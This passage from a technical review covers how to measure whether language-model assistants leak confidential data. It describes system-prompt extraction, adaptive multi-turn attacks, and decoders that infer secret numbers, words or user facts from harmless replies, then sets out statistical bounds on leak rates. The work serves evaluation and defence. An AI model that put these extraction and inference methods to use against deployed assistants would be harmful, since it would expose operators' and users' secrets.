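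These rates mostly measure how often attacks hijack a model, not how often a model discloses a secret. There is less direct evidence on secrets, but it supports the same conclusion. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that scores how much each incoming message looks like an attempt to extract the system prompt. It works well on naive single messages but has limitations against attackers who adapt over several messages.

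The adapted attacks also make LeakAgent's failure against SecAlign weaker evidence of security than it first appeared. None of the 12 defences proved robust, including Meta SecAlign, a later version of the same approach. This doesn't show that SecAlign would have leaked its system prompt, because the goal of the attack was different.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A company making a narrower claim can test against a more limited attacker. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests models that browse the web, lets an adaptive attacker query the defended system for up to ten rounds. It separately tests an attacker who refines an attack on a different system and then uses it unchanged on the defended one.

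Testing the manufacturer's claim requires a combination of the two, because the claim covers suppliers who can send only 20 emails but can practise without limit on their own copy of the assistant. A test that gave attackers 20 emails and no practice would be too easy to pass.

Adapting an attack can also weaken it, since a message written to get around one defence may be too contorted to work on any model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* checks for this by also sending its adapted messages to an undefended model. If they fail there too, their failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

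### Uses of the test

Tests of this kind are best at finding leaks. When an attacker recovers a planted string that is long and random, developers don't need a statistical argument to show that it leaked, and they can use the conversation to work out where to look for the cause. NEVAN's results suggest starting with the attacks that take the least effort, because many models failed after a single message.

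Simulated attacks can also help compare models or versions, provided that each faces equally skilled attackers making the same effort. Gandalf's random assignment comes close to this. Players of the general assistant solved 1.73 levels per session on average against GPT-4 and 1.50 against the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the larger model was the easier target. Restricting the assistant to summarising text lowered the average to 1.28 for GPT-4 and 1.01 for GPT-4o-mini. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the types of defence this way, because they had put more work into some than others.

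Comparisons can mislead even with random assignment. The general assistant was the easiest of the three set-ups by number of levels solved, but its hardest level had the lowest success rate, possibly because more weak players got through the earlier levels to attempt it.

A fixed set of attacks works well for catching regressions, which are old leaks that return after an update. The developer keeps every attack that has ever succeeded and replays them all, with fresh random strings, whenever the model or its instructions change. Each attack should run several times, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A rise in successes shows that the update made something worse. If successes stay at zero, old leaks have probably not returned, but this is little evidence about new ones, especially if the developer has trained the model to refuse those attacks. Nie and colleagues trained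 models this way on LeakAgent's messages. The similarity score on one model fell from 0.718 to 0.063 even when they ran LeakAgent afresh, but another automated attack still scored 0.155.

*Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach* (Sternak, Runje and colleagues, 2025) requires a secure system to keep the adversary's advantage small whatever effort the adversary makes, including computing power, time, money and the sophistication of the strategy. A series of failed attacks cannot show that a system meets this standard, because a test covers only the effort actually made. If every attack fails, the result can put a statistical limit on how often the same attacks would succeed if repeated, but not on what a better attacker could do.

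A useful record of a failed test for the manufacturer would therefore include who attacked the assistant, how long they practised on a copy, how many emails they sent, whether they knew the assistant's defences, and whether the same attacks worked with the defences removed.

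## Simulated attackers who infer the secret from ordinary answers

A model that refuses every request for its secret may still leak it while answering a question about something else. To test for this, the simulated adversary sends only harmless requests, collects the answers and works out which value of the secret would make them most likely. This requires knowing how the answers shift when the secret changes, which the adversary can't learn from a single answer. Fairoze and colleagues let their adversary learn it by practising on the public model with secrets of its own.

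### The predicate inference game

The test is a game between a challenger, who holds the secret, and an adversary. The adversary has to decide whether a predicate, meaning a statement about the model's context such as "the company is short of cash", is true.

1. Before the game, the adversary writes its own contexts for the public model, some with the predicate true and some with it false. It knows which is which because it wrote them.
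2. It sends harmless requests to the model under each context. From the replies, it estimates P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to request p when the predicate has the value b (1 for true, 0 for false).
3. The challenger sets up the model with a context that the adversary hasn't seen.
4. The adversary sends k requests to this model and can choose each one after reading the earlier replies.
5. For each value of b, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of all the replies, P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b), and guesses the value with the larger product.

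The multiplication makes weak clues useful. Suppose a supplier finds in practice that the manufacturer's assistant mentions a delivery date in its first sentence 30% of the time when the company is short of cash and 20% of the time otherwise. One such email is only 1.5 times as likely under a shortage. But if 10 of the assistant's 20 emails start this way, the whole set is about 15 times as likely under a shortage, even though none of the emails would look suspicious to a reviewer. A supplier who initially saw a 10% chance of a shortage can then raise it to 63%.

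A secret with many values works the same way, with one product for each value. There are too many possible replies to tabulate, so the adversary usually trains a small language model on the practice replies to use as its decoder. The decoder gives a probability for each value of the secret.

### Numbers that the models refused to give

In April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues played this game against eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model's system prompt held a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and an order not to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. For each model and length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and, for each secret, collected ten replies to each of 18 requests, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a quiz.

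As a control, they also asked each model directly for the secret, using five requests with four different secrets. The models refused all 160 times. These requests were much cruder than the attacks in the SaTML contest or NEVAN, so the control shows only that the models didn't reveal the number when asked directly.

The decoders did far better. The first three rows of the table give the share of secrets that they recovered whole.

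| Digits in the secret | Chance of a correct blind guess | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100% from six models, 99% from Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% from GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100% from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 82% from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 41% of individual digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro (chance is 10%) |

For a four-digit PIN, a success rate of 82% means at least 13.0 of its 13.3 bits leaked. Success rates for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano stayed near chance for secrets of four or more digits, although the decoders still guessed the first digit of Grok 4.1 Fast's eight-digit secrets correctly more than 30% of the time.

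These are the best scores over all the requests, decoders and numbers of replies that the researchers tried, so they somewhat overstate how well the attack works. Lists of random numbers as long as the secret leaked most, while open-ended writing and two-turn chats leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. A purchasing assistant may never have a reason to produce lists of random numbers.

How the researchers split their data also affects what the scores for short secrets mean. They trained each decoder on 80% of the 1,000 secrets and tested it on another 10%. Because there are only 100 two-digit numbers, every two-digit value in the test set had also appeared in training. The decoder could therefore learn what the replies look like for each value separately, without learning a general rule. Fairoze and colleagues defend this as realistic because a real adversary can also practise on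 all 100 values. That is a fair argument for a two-digit secret and for the manufacturer's reserve price, which has only 16 possible values, but it doesn't apply to secrets with too many values to try.

The four-digit results can't come from this kind of lookup. Only five of the 98 test values had appeared in training, and for the attack that reached 82%, the researchers kept the training and test values completely separate.

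Scores were much lower in a further experiment that also kept two-digit training and test values apart and put three other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoder recovered the whole two-digit secret 38% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 54% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates varied widely between runs because each run tested only ten values. For four digits, the rates were 1.4% and 2.3%, at least 140 times the chance rate but far below the earlier 82% and 44%. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the best scores clearly depend on conditions that favour the adversary.

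Practising the attack costs little. At August 2026 prices, the full set of practice queries for two-digit secrets cost $134 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $523 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more elaborate attack on four-digit secrets cost about $5,000 and $11,400, respectively. The adversary pays once and can then use the decoder against anyone who deploys the same model.

An adversary who deliberately shapes the output can learn more than one who only reads it. Such an adversary recovered all nine digits of a US Social Security number from a test assistant in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

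### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from the model's efforts to keep the secret. A model with orders to protect the number 73 tends to leave 73 out when it lists random numbers, and the gap is readable. They call this suppression and measure it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the protected value appears among the N-digit numbers that the model produces, and 10⁻ᴺ is how often it would appear by chance. A value of 0 means that the model uses the number as often as chance would, and 1 means that it never does.

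If a model never lists its secret number, the omission becomes noticeable after enough answers, as it does with a PIN that a model always avoids. An adversary could find a two-digit secret from 23 lists of 20 numbers if the model chose all the other numbers equally often. Real models favour some numbers, so a value may be missing only because the model rarely picks it. In the practice phase, the adversary learns which numbers are often missing even when they are not the secret.

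But avoiding a single number can't be the whole explanation. The attack that reached 82% recovers a four-digit secret from left to right, requesting about 100 new random numbers at each step. If a model avoided only 7304, it would still use 999 of the 1,000 numbers that begin with 7, so 100 random numbers would reveal almost nothing about the first digit. Yet the first digit is generally the easiest to recover. The secret must therefore also affect how often the model uses many similar numbers, an effect the formula doesn't measure.

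The evidence across models is also mixed. Fairoze and colleagues ranked the eight models by suppression and by leakage, and the two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (identical rankings would give 1). But this mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leaky models in this analysis, the correlation fell to 0.50, and three points are too few to distinguish that from no relationship. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

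Changing the wording of the order gives better evidence, because the model stays the same. When a long, formal policy protected a two-digit number, the decoder got 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right. It got 43% under the standard order and 5%, which is below chance, under a one-line request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern. The researchers had trained the decoder only on the standard order, so it may have failed on the one-line request because the traces looked different, not because they were gone. But suppression also almost disappeared under that request, which supports the researchers' explanation. They asked for the secret directly under only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether a casual order makes a model more likely to reveal the number when asked.

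Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. The decoder got 66% to 71% of the secret number's digits right under all five wordings. One wording presented the number only as an account PIN in a file of personal notes, with a general instruction to treat the whole file as confidential. So the assumption that the attack requires the operator to single out the value to protect doesn't hold for every model.

Other text in the context can hide the secret, but again not for every model. When the researchers put the number in a notes file and surrounded it with a biography full of other numbers, the recovery rate for whole two-digit secrets fell to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1%, the chance rate, for GPT-5.4, but it was 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone vouching for the manufacturer's assistant would have to test the particular model it runs on, with as much text in the context as it has in actual use.

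Training seems to strengthen the effect. Fairoze and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model, at four stages of its training. Without any information, an adversary has 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number. The decoder had 2.91 bits left after seeing replies from the earliest version, and 1.37 after seeing replies from the final one. Most of the drop between those versions came when the developers trained the model on example answers, and much of the rest came when they rewarded it for correct ones. These results cover only one model. The researchers treat their broader claim that more capable models leak more as suggestive, because the correlation behind it loses statistical significance if either of two models is left out.

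The digit results may also not carry over to real secrets, even when the adversary knows their length, as this attack requires. The test secrets were uniformly random, while people often choose PINs that look like dates, and prices fall within a narrow range. Such patterns could help the adversary by leaving fewer values to consider, but they could also change how the model treats the number.

### Facts about a person

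Because most confidential information isn't numeric, Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could detect facts about a user in the messages an assistant writes. They took one fictional user and a set of writing tasks from CIMemories, the benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of the user's facts. The decoder had to determine whether each of 15 facts had been in the context when the model wrote the message.

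The decoder, a small open model trained on such messages, had the 0.319 advantage mentioned above, compared with 0.058 for a judge that looked only for explicit mentions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an email to explain changes in the user's productivity at work. The email described a court case, which both the decoder and the judge detected. It didn't mention that the user had read two books about adoption, but the decoder detected that too.

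The decoder's advantage comes with many false alarms. It flagged 64% of the facts that were in the context and 32% of those that weren't. The explicit-mention judge had a false-positive rate of 2.4%. At the same rate, the decoder found 14% of the facts and the judge found 8%. If one customer in ten has a medical condition, only 18% of the customers flagged at the decoder's usual setting would have it, and 39% at the stricter setting. An insurer could use these flags to raise prices for a group, but could rarely be sure about one person.

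The test also assumes an adversary who already has a list of facts about this user and wants to know which ones are in the assistant's context. It covers only one user and one model, and revealing that a fact is in the context leaks less than revealing its details.

### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West tested whether an ordinary reader with no practice on the model can detect an inference leak. They gave each of seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model, acting as the reader, was then shown two stories and one of the secret words, and had to pick the story written when the model had been given that word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

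The secret word never appeared in any story, but the reader was still right between 64% and 79% of the time for five of the seven models. Some of these leaks would be obvious to a person. For example, a model whose secret word was "violin" wrote a story that described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

The evidence is weaker than 420 comparisons per model would suggest, because the comparisons reused the same 15 stories, one for each word. A single unusual story would affect 56 of them, yet the paper's significance tests treat them as independent. The finding did hold up with 15 other words, common nouns drawn at random, for which four of the five main models still scored between 60% and 70%.

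Holtzman and West then gave the models a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. The reader's accuracy fell below chance for every model except DeepSeek V3.2, where it was 47%. One model, whose secret word was "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. The reader looked for the story that resembled the word and so picked the wrong one.

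A score below chance also reveals information, because an adversary can reverse every answer. With GPT-5.4, the reader was right only 9% of the time, so the opposite choice would have been right 91% of the time. These tests put the secret in the system prompt, where no model leaked that much under the milder order. When Holtzman and West put the secret in the user's message instead, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 94% even under the milder order. The adversary has to know that reversing helps, but it could learn this from a few practice rounds with its own secrets.

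A reader who knows a model's habits can learn about the secret from what a story leaves out. Under the stronger order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, though the secrets were other words. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew about the habit and saw a story without a lighthouse could narrow the 15 words down to four or five.

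The stronger order did help against an adversary who has to name the word. With up to 20 guesses, readers named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the milder order and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger order protects a word that the adversary has no idea about, but it can help an adversary who already suspects a particular word and wants to check.

The leak also depended on how much freedom the writing task allowed. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but only one of the five models tested on them, Llama 4 Maverick, leaked clearly. For short jokes, the reader scored between 46% and 55%, no better than chance, and the models mostly told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A supplier email allows less freedom than a story and more than a stock joke, and neither experiment tested anything quite like it.

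### How the verdict depends on the decoder

Whether GPT-5.4's stories appeared to leak the secret depended on which model read them. Accuracy was 42% with GPT-5.4 itself as the reader and 43% with Claude Opus 4.6, both below chance, which may indicate a reversed signal. With DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy was exactly 50%, so an assessor who used only that reader would have reported no leak.

A stronger reader can also match more stories correctly than the model that wrote them. DeepSeek V3.2 matched 78% of its own stories correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched 87% of them. But Opus was slightly less accurate on stories by Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than those models were themselves, so no single reader was best for every model's stories.

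The same problem affects trained decoders. Fairoze and colleagues gave six models a one-digit secret and 178 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tried four decoders, each using a different feature of the replies. The table shows how often each decoder recovered the digit for three of the models. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| What the decoder used | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
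|---|---|---|---|
| How often each digit appears | 16% | 70% | 19% |
| Length of the reply | 54% | 58% | 41% |
| Writing style | 34% | 39% | 13% |
| Overall meaning | 63% | 13% | 10% |

A tester who looked only at digits would have had no firm evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the secret, because 16% isn't significantly above chance in 80 trials. The tester would have missed the leaks from the other two models by looking only at meaning. Removing every digit from the replies barely changed the results of the last three decoders, so these models weren't just writing out the secret. The experiment also shows that replies to real users' requests can leak a one-digit secret even when nobody wrote the requests to extract anything.

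Trying many decoders creates the opposite risk of seeming to find a leak by luck. The researchers checked for this by retraining the decoders on the same replies after shuffling the secrets, which left nothing to learn. None of the 42 shuffled versions scored significantly above chance.

Even the result for short jokes may depend on what the decoder knows. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and a joke about a library for the other four. When it had no secret word, it told the library joke all 15 times. Anyone who knew this could infer from the atom joke that the model had a secret word, with an advantage of 0.73 on these samples. The sample is small, and the system prompts differed in more than the secret word, so the joke may reflect the prompt's general wording. The decoder in the experiment couldn't have noticed the pattern because it hadn't seen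 the model's answers without a secret word.

The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of decoder. The attack that recovered 82% of Claude Opus 4.6's four-digit secrets builds each request on the digits it has already guessed. With fixed requests, the rate was 44%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapting the requests lowered the rate from 44% to 23%. This may be because a wrong early guess spoils every later request, but Fairoze and colleagues conclude only that the benefit varies between models.

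*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on assistants that adapt to their users. Its simulated adversary sends ordinary requests and infers the user's preferences and circumstances from the assistant's choices. Each attack gets a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its inferences that are correct with the share of the hidden facts it finds. On the same assistants, the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100 and the new attack scored 0.619. Some of the earlier attacks were unlikely to do well because they aim to extract stored text, which these assistants didn't expose. A fairer comparison is between two versions of the new attack, each using about 15 follow-up requests. The version that chose each request based on earlier answers scored 0.651, and the version with a fixed sequence scored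 0.281. The assistant's first answer alone gave a score of 0.003, so a test that examined one answer per user would have found almost nothing.

These attacks are easier if the adversary can practise on the same model, but it may not need to. In the digit experiment, a decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro and applied to Claude Opus 4.6's replies reduced the uncertainty about a two-digit secret from 6.64 bits to 4.9. A decoder trained on Opus itself reduced it to 4.2. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* describes an adversary that uses harmless requests and a weaker stand-in model to infer what is in a stronger model's context. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against models that process both images and text. Keeping the model's identity secret is therefore weak protection.

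### Newer models

Both main experiments used models from early 2026 or before, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either on later ones. The closest test is *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which covered five newer models. The researchers gave each model a fictional user's notes, added three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt, and had it reply to a routine message about a hotel, flight or dinner. A second language model read the reply and was allowed up to three guesses at a private fact about the user. The researchers counted a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. From the leak rate, they subtracted the rate at which the second model named the same fact when the notes didn't contain it.

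The tests covered only cases in which the model could complete the task without using the sensitive records. When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash never named the sensitive fact, and Sonnet-5.5 named it in 0.9% of cases. But the simulated attacker still inferred it in 25% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol and 16% for each of the other two models. Many of these leaks came from attempts to be helpful. For a user with diabetes, a model might ask the hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

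This mechanism differs from suppression because the model acts on the secret instead of avoiding it. GPT-6.1-Sol leaked almost exactly as often when Huang and colleagues removed the name of the condition from the records and left only details such as the supplies the user had bought. If suppression caused the leaks, removing the name would have changed how often they occurred, because the model would no longer have had a particular word to avoid.

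The gap between direct disclosures and inference leaks depends partly on how the researchers defined them. They counted a reply as direct disclosure only if it contained a word from a short list, such as "diabetes" or "diabetic". A reply that mentioned carrying insulin or asked for a halal meal counted as an inference leak, although most people would say it gave the secret away. A stricter judge of the text would therefore have caught some of these leaks.

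More reasoning before answering reduced direct disclosure more than it reduced correct inference. Without the instruction not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol named the fact in 18% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 5% at its highest. The reader's first guess was right in 42% of cases at the lowest setting and still right in 35% at the highest.

The reader in this test was a single model that had not been trained on replies from the five models tested, and it saw each reply separately. In the earlier experiments, trained decoders and larger sets of replies often revealed much more, so the rates of 16% to 25% are lower bounds on how often a prepared adversary could infer the secret.

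## Turning attack results into a number

Suppose simulated suppliers hold 300 conversations with the manufacturer's purchasing assistant, and it discloses neither the reserve price nor the cash shortage. The true leak rate may still be above zero. If the assistant leaked in one conversation in 500, a test of this size would find no leaks more than half the time. But a tester can use the result to calculate a plausible upper limit on the rate.

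### No leaks in n trials

Let p be the chance that one conversation leaks. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. It reaches 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper confidence limit is the leak rate p above which a test of n conversations would finish without a leak less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n unless the test is very small. For 300 conversations without a leak, the limit is 1.0%, and an assistant with that leak rate would leak about 100 times in 10,000 conversations.

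The 95% means that testers who always calculate the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. This guarantee no longer holds if they choose which results to report. An assistant that leaks in 1% of conversations will pass a 300-conversation test about 5% of the time, so a team that keeps repeating the test has a better than even chance of a clean result within 14 attempts. A team that finds a leak and fixes it also has to restart the count with new conversations.

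In the control experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. Pooling the models gives an upper limit of 1.9% on the success rate per request. Each model received only 20 requests, so the limit for any one model is 13.9%. The requests also used only five wordings. If a model's response depends entirely on the wording, there were only five trials per model, and up to 45% of similar wordings could succeed. These limits apply only to direct requests, and inference from the same models' other answers revealed many of their secrets.

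### When some trials leak

The same reasoning works if k of the n trials leak. The upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer leaks would happen 5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials from n. The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more leaks would happen 5% of the time. The upper and lower limits form the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Because each end has a 5% chance of error, this is a 90% interval. A 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end. With three leaks in 300 conversations, the observed rate is 1.0% and the 90% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.6%.

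| Test conversations | Leaks found | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks in 10,000 conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 157 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 256 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

A tester can treat inference leaks the same way by counting each guess by a decoder as one trial. The manufacturer claims that no supplier can name the reserve price with a probability above 1 in 8 after 20 emails. Suppose a tester runs 300 exchanges of 20 emails, each with a randomly chosen price, and the decoder names the price 19 times, about as often as blind guessing would. The upper limit is then 9.2%, which is below 12.5%, so the claim holds up for this decoder.

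The limit for the cash shortage is an advantage of at most 0.05. Checking it requires a larger test because advantage is the difference between two rates, and both have sampling error. If the decoder answers "yes" about half the time, the tester needs roughly 540 exchanges with a shortage and 540 without, even if the observed advantage is zero.

### Many answers to the same prompt

Testers often collect one answer per prompt using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Deployed models usually pick tokens partly at random, so they can give answers that a greedy test never produces. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead draw many answers to each prompt and bound the leakage over all the answers the model might give.

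They score each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak) and calculate four limits. Each limit holds with a chosen confidence, 1 − α, and requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

- The binary bound is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks, for scores that are only 0 or 1.
- The general bound limits the chance that the next answer scores above x, for every x at once. It is the observed share of answers above x plus a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n).
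- The expectation bound limits the average score.
- The standard deviation bound limits how much the scores vary around that average.

The general bound covers partial leaks, but it is much looser when a test finds no leaks. Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 answers per prompt and 99% confidence. If none of those answers leaks, the binary bound is 0.45%, while the general bound can't go below its margin of 4.7%. An assessor who needs to show that leaks are rare should therefore define a leak as a yes-or-no event where possible.

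Scholten and colleagues' main experiments concern unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information from a model's weights. One model had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and its greedy answers to questions about them suggested that it had. But when they sampled answers and searched them for the relevant keyword, the upper limit on the leak rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. With 1,024 answers, the limit can exceed 10% only if about 8% or more of them contained the keyword, so these high limits don't come only from a wide margin of error.

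As a remedy, they proposed training the model with a penalty for varied answers to questions about the forgotten material, then turning off random sampling whenever the model is confident. In their tests, this greatly reduced the spread of leakage scores.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked what happens when an adversary can repeat a question and keep the most revealing answer. Their measure is the expected score of the worst of k answers. If c of n sampled answers leak, the estimate for one question is

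leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all clean. The researchers drew 200 answers to each question about a set of fictional authors and counted a leak when an answer implied the correct one. The table gives the average over the questions when random sampling is unrestricted. NPO is an unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely.

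| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| NPO with a penalty on varied answers | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.764 |
| RULE, the method the researchers propose | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the authors' data | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |

The penalty that Scholten and colleagues proposed didn't help here, though this was a different model. In the last row, a model that had never seen the data still gave 62% of the answers within 128 tries, because it could guess them. Another test asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the retrained model gave the right answer, 669, in one of its 64 tries. Only the excess over such a model is evidence of leakage, and for NPO at 128 answers that excess is 0.12 of the measured 0.745. The Harry Potter experiment has no such baseline,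 so some of its keyword matches may also have been guesses.

RULE has the opposite problem. It gives correct answers far less often than a model that never saw the data, so an adversary might be able to identify the right answer by noticing which one RULE gives unusually rarely. Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test for this, but the effect would resemble the suppression of protected numbers.

Their results also show that a tester can't extrapolate from an average leak rate, because some questions leak easily and others hardly ever. If every question had leaked in 20.6% of NPO's answers, 128 tries would almost certainly have revealed all of them, but the actual leak@128 was 0.745. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the growth in leakage with the curve L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−γ), where L_k is leak@k and a smaller γ means slower growth.

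Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. It barely rose with more tries when the settings kept the model close to its most likely answers, so a limit measured under one setting doesn't apply to an assistant that runs under another.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A company might test 1,000 emails before release and then receive a million. If the test finds no leaks, the confidence limit still allows up to 3,000 in the million, which is too loose to be much use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tighten it by measuring how close each test email came to producing a leak, which differs between emails even when none of them produced one.

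They measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to a particular query shows the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, so most of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. Extreme value theory describes how the highest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets larger. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

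The forecast has three steps.

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

If the line holds, −log p for the worst query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 supplier emails would make the assistant leak once in 10⁸ answers, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and it halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is one in 100 for the worst of 10,000 emails and one in 10 for the worst of 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 emails would almost certainly have found no leaks.

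Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

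The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed were wrong by an average factor of more than 1,000, averaged on a log scale. When such a forecast predicts one leak in a million answers, the true rate could be one in a thousand.

Most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Without them, a tester can sample each query repeatedly and count the harmful answers. Smaller tests that did this, with 100 to 500 answers per query, still produced accurate forecasts. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But sampling can't measure an elicitation probability of one in 10⁸, so a company that relies on it can forecast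 only if some of its test emails already cause occasional leaks.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study adversaries who change their queries in response to the model's answers, and their forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their experiments covered dangerous instructions and misaligned actions, such as seeking power, but not leaks of secrets. The forecast could work for disclosures, where a program can check each answer. But an inference leak may be spread over many harmless answers, none of which has an elicitation probability to measure.

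A forecast is most useful as a warning that leaks are likely to follow a test that found none. Unlike a Clopper-Pearson limit, it comes with no guarantee.

### Bits per query

Another way to extend a test result is to ask how many queries an adversary would need. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, argue that this number varies inversely with the information that each reply reveals. If I is the mutual information, in bits, between one reply and the adversary's target, and ε is the acceptable chance of failure, their minimum is

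N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Halving the information each reply leaks would double the number of queries an attack needs. A company could use a measured leakage rate to set a limit on queries per user.

The experiments covered seven models and three families of attack: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had supposedly unlearned. Each attack was tested with different limits on what the adversary could see. An adversary that saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the model's written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

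If the inverse relationship is exact, a plot of log N against log I has a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. For attacks that only rephrased fixed requests, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so the number of queries depended little on how much the replies revealed. No adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the formula's minimum.

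The estimate of I matters most for a company that wants to rely on the formula. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small network on top of a fixed language model, RoBERTa, to detect the relationship between replies and successful attacks. They used three estimation methods and took the highest result. All three give lower bounds on mutual information, because they leave out any pattern the network misses. The researchers call this conservative, but I is in the denominator, so an estimate that is too low makes the minimum number of queries too high. A defender would then overestimate how many queries an attack needs.

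Suppose each reply reveals 0.1 bits but the network's estimate is only 0.02. For a 1% chance of failure, the formula then gives a minimum of 332 queries instead of 66. A company that capped users at 300 queries would think it was safe. Setting a safe cap requires an upper bound on I, which a trained estimator doesn't provide.

The formula itself also fails for small secrets. If a reply states a yes-or-no secret outright, it reveals one bit and the adversary needs one query, but for ε = 1% the formula requires almost seven. Fano's inequality, the standard result that the proof starts from, gives a different minimum when the two values are equally likely:

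N ≥ [1 − h(ε)] / I, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

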